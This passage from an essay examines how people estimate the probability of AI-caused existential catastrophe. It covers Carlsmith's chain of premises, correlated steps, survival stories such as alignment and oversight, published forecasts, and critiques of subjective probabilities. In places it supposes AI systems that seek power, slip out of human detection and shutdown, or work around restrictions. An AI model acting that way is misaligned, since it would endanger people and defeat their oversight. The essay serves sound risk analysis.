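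Most of the news since 2021 has been about what AI can do, which bears mainly on the first premise. Being certain of that premise would raise Carlsmith's original total only from 5.1% to 7.9% if his other figures stayed the same. Getting much higher than that requires changing one's mind about what the systems would aim at or whether people could stop them.

### Steps that rise and fall together

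The most common mistake with such a chain is to estimate each step separately and then multiply as if the steps were independent. Suppose AI research is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. If it is easy, each of the six steps has a 95% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 45% chance. Each step then has a 70% chance on average, and multiplying six of those gives 12%. But the chance that all six steps happen is 73.5% if research is easy and 0.8% if it is hard, so the correct probability is the average of those two, 37%.

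The independent calculation is wrong because each step that comes true changes the probability of the next. If the first step comes true, the easy world becomes more likely, and the chance of the second step rises from 70% to 79%. Real steps share causes too. For example, a training method whose results carried over well to new problems would support steps 2, 3 and 4. The dependence can also be negative. An alarming incident that made step 6 more believable might frighten governments into action that made step 5 less likely.

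Adding steps also tends to lower the total, because people are reluctant to assign any step a probability as high as 98%. Three steps at 80% give 51%, while twelve give 7%, even if the longer list only divides the same scenario into smaller steps. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried to guard against it by redoing his calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, since he already knew the answer from the longer version. He also notes that a short list can have the opposite problem and hide how many things have to happen.

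A chain of steps also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5% excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI or AI does fatal harm without seeking power, so he regards it as a lower bound.

### Ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne base the calculation on the ways humanity could survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must have failed, and each can fail in two ways.

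| Survival story | Premise that fails | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | AI becomes extremely powerful | The science proves too hard | Rapid progress, and the money and talent behind it |
| Cultural plateau | AI becomes extremely powerful | Humanity bans the research | Every country has a reason to carry on |
| Alignment | Powerful AI destroys humanity | The systems' goals keep them from doing it | Competition for resources, and people's own plans to control AI |
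| Oversight | Powerful AI destroys humanity | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks add up over a long time |

If any of steps 1 to 4 fails, the result is roughly a technical plateau. Alignment corresponds to the failure of step 6, and oversight to one way step 5 could fail. No step's failure corresponds to a cultural plateau, because the six steps describe what AI could do and assume that people let it.

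Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of working after the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% each, it is 66%, and at 90% each, it is one in ten thousand. Cappelen and his co-authors think 90% is far too high for any of the four. They say that even if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of working, keeping the total risk under 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight would work if both plateaus failed.

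Their figures cover a few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with a forecast for the next decade. A yearly risk of 0.1%, which might look tolerable to a government, compounds to 63% over a thousand years. The figures also leave out futures in which AI rules but people run their own private lives, which many other writers would count as an existential catastrophe.

The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that this method has the opposite bias from Carlsmith's. Listing ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound on the risk because the list misses some, and listing ways to survive gives an upper bound for the same reason. Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman systems, none of which people control, where each stops the others from taking over. He suggests using both methods and checking them against each other. For instance, someone who accepts Carlsmith's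 later figure of more than 10% by 2070 and gives each survival story a 50% chance has a lower bound above their upper bound. Unless the two methods define catastrophe differently, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their figure is an upper bound and add the world of many systems as a fifth story, but they doubt they have missed much else. They argue that if you list the reasons a friend might skip your party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, the real reason will seldom be one you left out. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is. People know why guests skip parties because they have seen many do it, but nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside machines far more capable than itself.

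### What the word-relations premise is worth

The same arithmetic can show how much of the danger depends on language models. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current architectures, including their reinforcement learning and tools, are enough to produce superintelligence. Suppose also that the risk of existential catastrophe over some period is 20% if they are enough and 5% if they aren't. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The total is

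0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

If someone then proved that current architectures could never be enough, the total would fall to 5%.

| Chance that current architectures are enough | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 6.5% |
| 0% | 5% |

With these numbers, showing that language models don't lead to superintelligence would remove 60% of the risk. The total would fall to zero only if the risk without language models were also zero, which a critic has to argue separately. A proof that covered only pure text predictors would hardly change the 50%.

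The remaining 5% has several sources. Somebody might build a dangerous system on another design, such as those LeCun and Sutton favour. If such a design had a 20% chance of arriving within the period and carried the same 20% risk, it would account for four of the five percentage points. A later arrival would postpone the danger, so the probability would be higher over a longer period.

People could also misuse AI, so a catastrophe may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended. Sienicki and Sienicki treat misuse as a separate route to catastrophe, along with careless organisations and competition that rewards unsafe use. They argue that we can infer little about the total risk from blocking one route until someone has examined the others and the weaknesses they share. They deliberately give no figure for any route. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity but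 how are humans supposed to process*, report the worry that AI could soon help unskilled people make viruses or poisons. Such attacks probably add more to the risk of disaster than to the risk of ending humanity.

Gradual loss of control, as when a government forgets how to write its own budget, can happen without an attack and perhaps without superintelligence. Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher affiliated with Cambridge, worries most that AI will worsen existing problems such as surveillance and inequality. His research suggests that societies rarely collapse from one cause, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). Any calculation that adds up separate routes to catastrophe therefore misses the possibility that several moderate failures combine to cause one.

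### Where the published figures come from

People in the field call their estimate of the risk "p(doom)", the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it, and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation. The most quoted figure of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He wrote on X in September that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at over 10%. According to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that this was "not unreasonable".

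| Who | What they estimated | By when | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 89 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | An AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction | Within thirty years | 10 to 20% |
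| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Alexander, 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | No date | 20% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Same question as the AI researchers | No date | Median 10% |

The dates matter as much as the percentages. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but gives his deadline as 2030, as does The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). That date comes from Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had started the argument. He wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no percentage.

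We can compare forecasts over different periods by converting them to yearly rates. A steady risk that adds up to 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, and one that adds up to 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.005% a year, roughly 200 times smaller. The real risk would hardly be steady, but no plausible adjustment closes a gap that large. The superforecasters have underestimated AI before, as with the Millennium problem. That is a reason to doubt their forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to doubt their judgment on steps 5 and 6, where knowing how wars, governments and disasters usually go may help.

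The researchers disagreed widely. Their mean answer was three times the median because a minority gave very high answers, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a finding that experts fall into two camps. Those who see AI as a tool that people can control give low figures, and those who see it as an agent that people can't control give high ones. The paper also notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25% and continued to build AI.

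Personal estimates come from weighing arguments, not from a formula. Hinton calls his a gut feeling. Pinker gives Alexander's range as one in five to one in three, but the higher figure dates from 2023 and the lower one from June 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander weighs arguments on a smaller question, how long AI would take to spread through the economy. He starts from a middling guess that "won’t make the smart experts shout at me too hard", then lists reasons for a shorter delay, such as AI that can install itself, and for a longer one, mainly regulation. This method is sensible, but another careful person could use it and reach a very different number.

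Language models seem to agree with each other much more than the people do. Julian Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the researchers' question five times each. The middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Loss of control was the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

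The models' answers shouldn't be counted as the opinions of 241 more experts. In 18% of their explanations the models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the published polls were probably in their training data. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. One would expect models that learned from much the same text to agree, and their agreement could give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

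### Guesses with a percentage sign

Pinker objects that figures like these are not measurements. He points out that Alexander's range makes human extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, but that comparison alone does not discredit the range. His more serious objection, which he made to Alexander, is that bets are valuable but should be about "verifiable predictions". Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and human survival to 2036 would not refute Hubinger's 10%, since he thought survival much more likely. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, also mocks the habit of making up a number when a question has too many parts to keep in mind.

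Narayanan and Kapoor make the objection precise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does, but there are no past cases of superintelligence. The second is to deduce the probability from an accepted theory, as one can with dice, but there is no such theory of AI catastrophe. That leaves only subjective judgment. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise but object to basing public policy on them.

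The critics are right that these are guesses. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that a subjective probability describes a person's confidence, and that the theory requires only that their probabilities be consistent with one another. Guesses can also share a bias. Carlsmith says that most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's centre for risk analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones.

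Carlsmith gives numbers anyway because words are vaguer. "A significant risk" can mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, and they may never find out that they disagree. Numbers also make contradictions easier to notice. Someone who gives every step 90% and the conclusion 5% has made a mistake that would be easy to miss if they had said "likely" and "unlikely". And a government that refuses to estimate the risk and does nothing is still acting as if the risk were small.

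Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the predictions vary so widely that we can learn little about the world from them. That is a fair criticism of the overall probabilities, but less fair of the estimates for individual steps. Within a year or two, we will know whether a developer's AI has crossed a threshold for automating research and whether models in new tests still work around restrictions. Forecasters can be scored on those questions, which partly meets Pinker's demand. The last steps are much harder to test in advance. Warnings may also change the outcome. A forecast of AI catastrophe that frightened people into preventing it would look as foolish afterwards as the physicist Heinz von Foerster's 1960 calculation that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

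How much the guesswork matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With 8.2 billion people alive, the rule would save about 3 million lives on average if the superforecasters are right and 82 million if Hubinger is, so it would be worth a great deal of money on either estimate. Stopping all advanced AI research for decades would cost far more, and we would lose whatever medicines the research would have produced. Whether that is worthwhile could depend on whether the risk is 0.38% or 10%.
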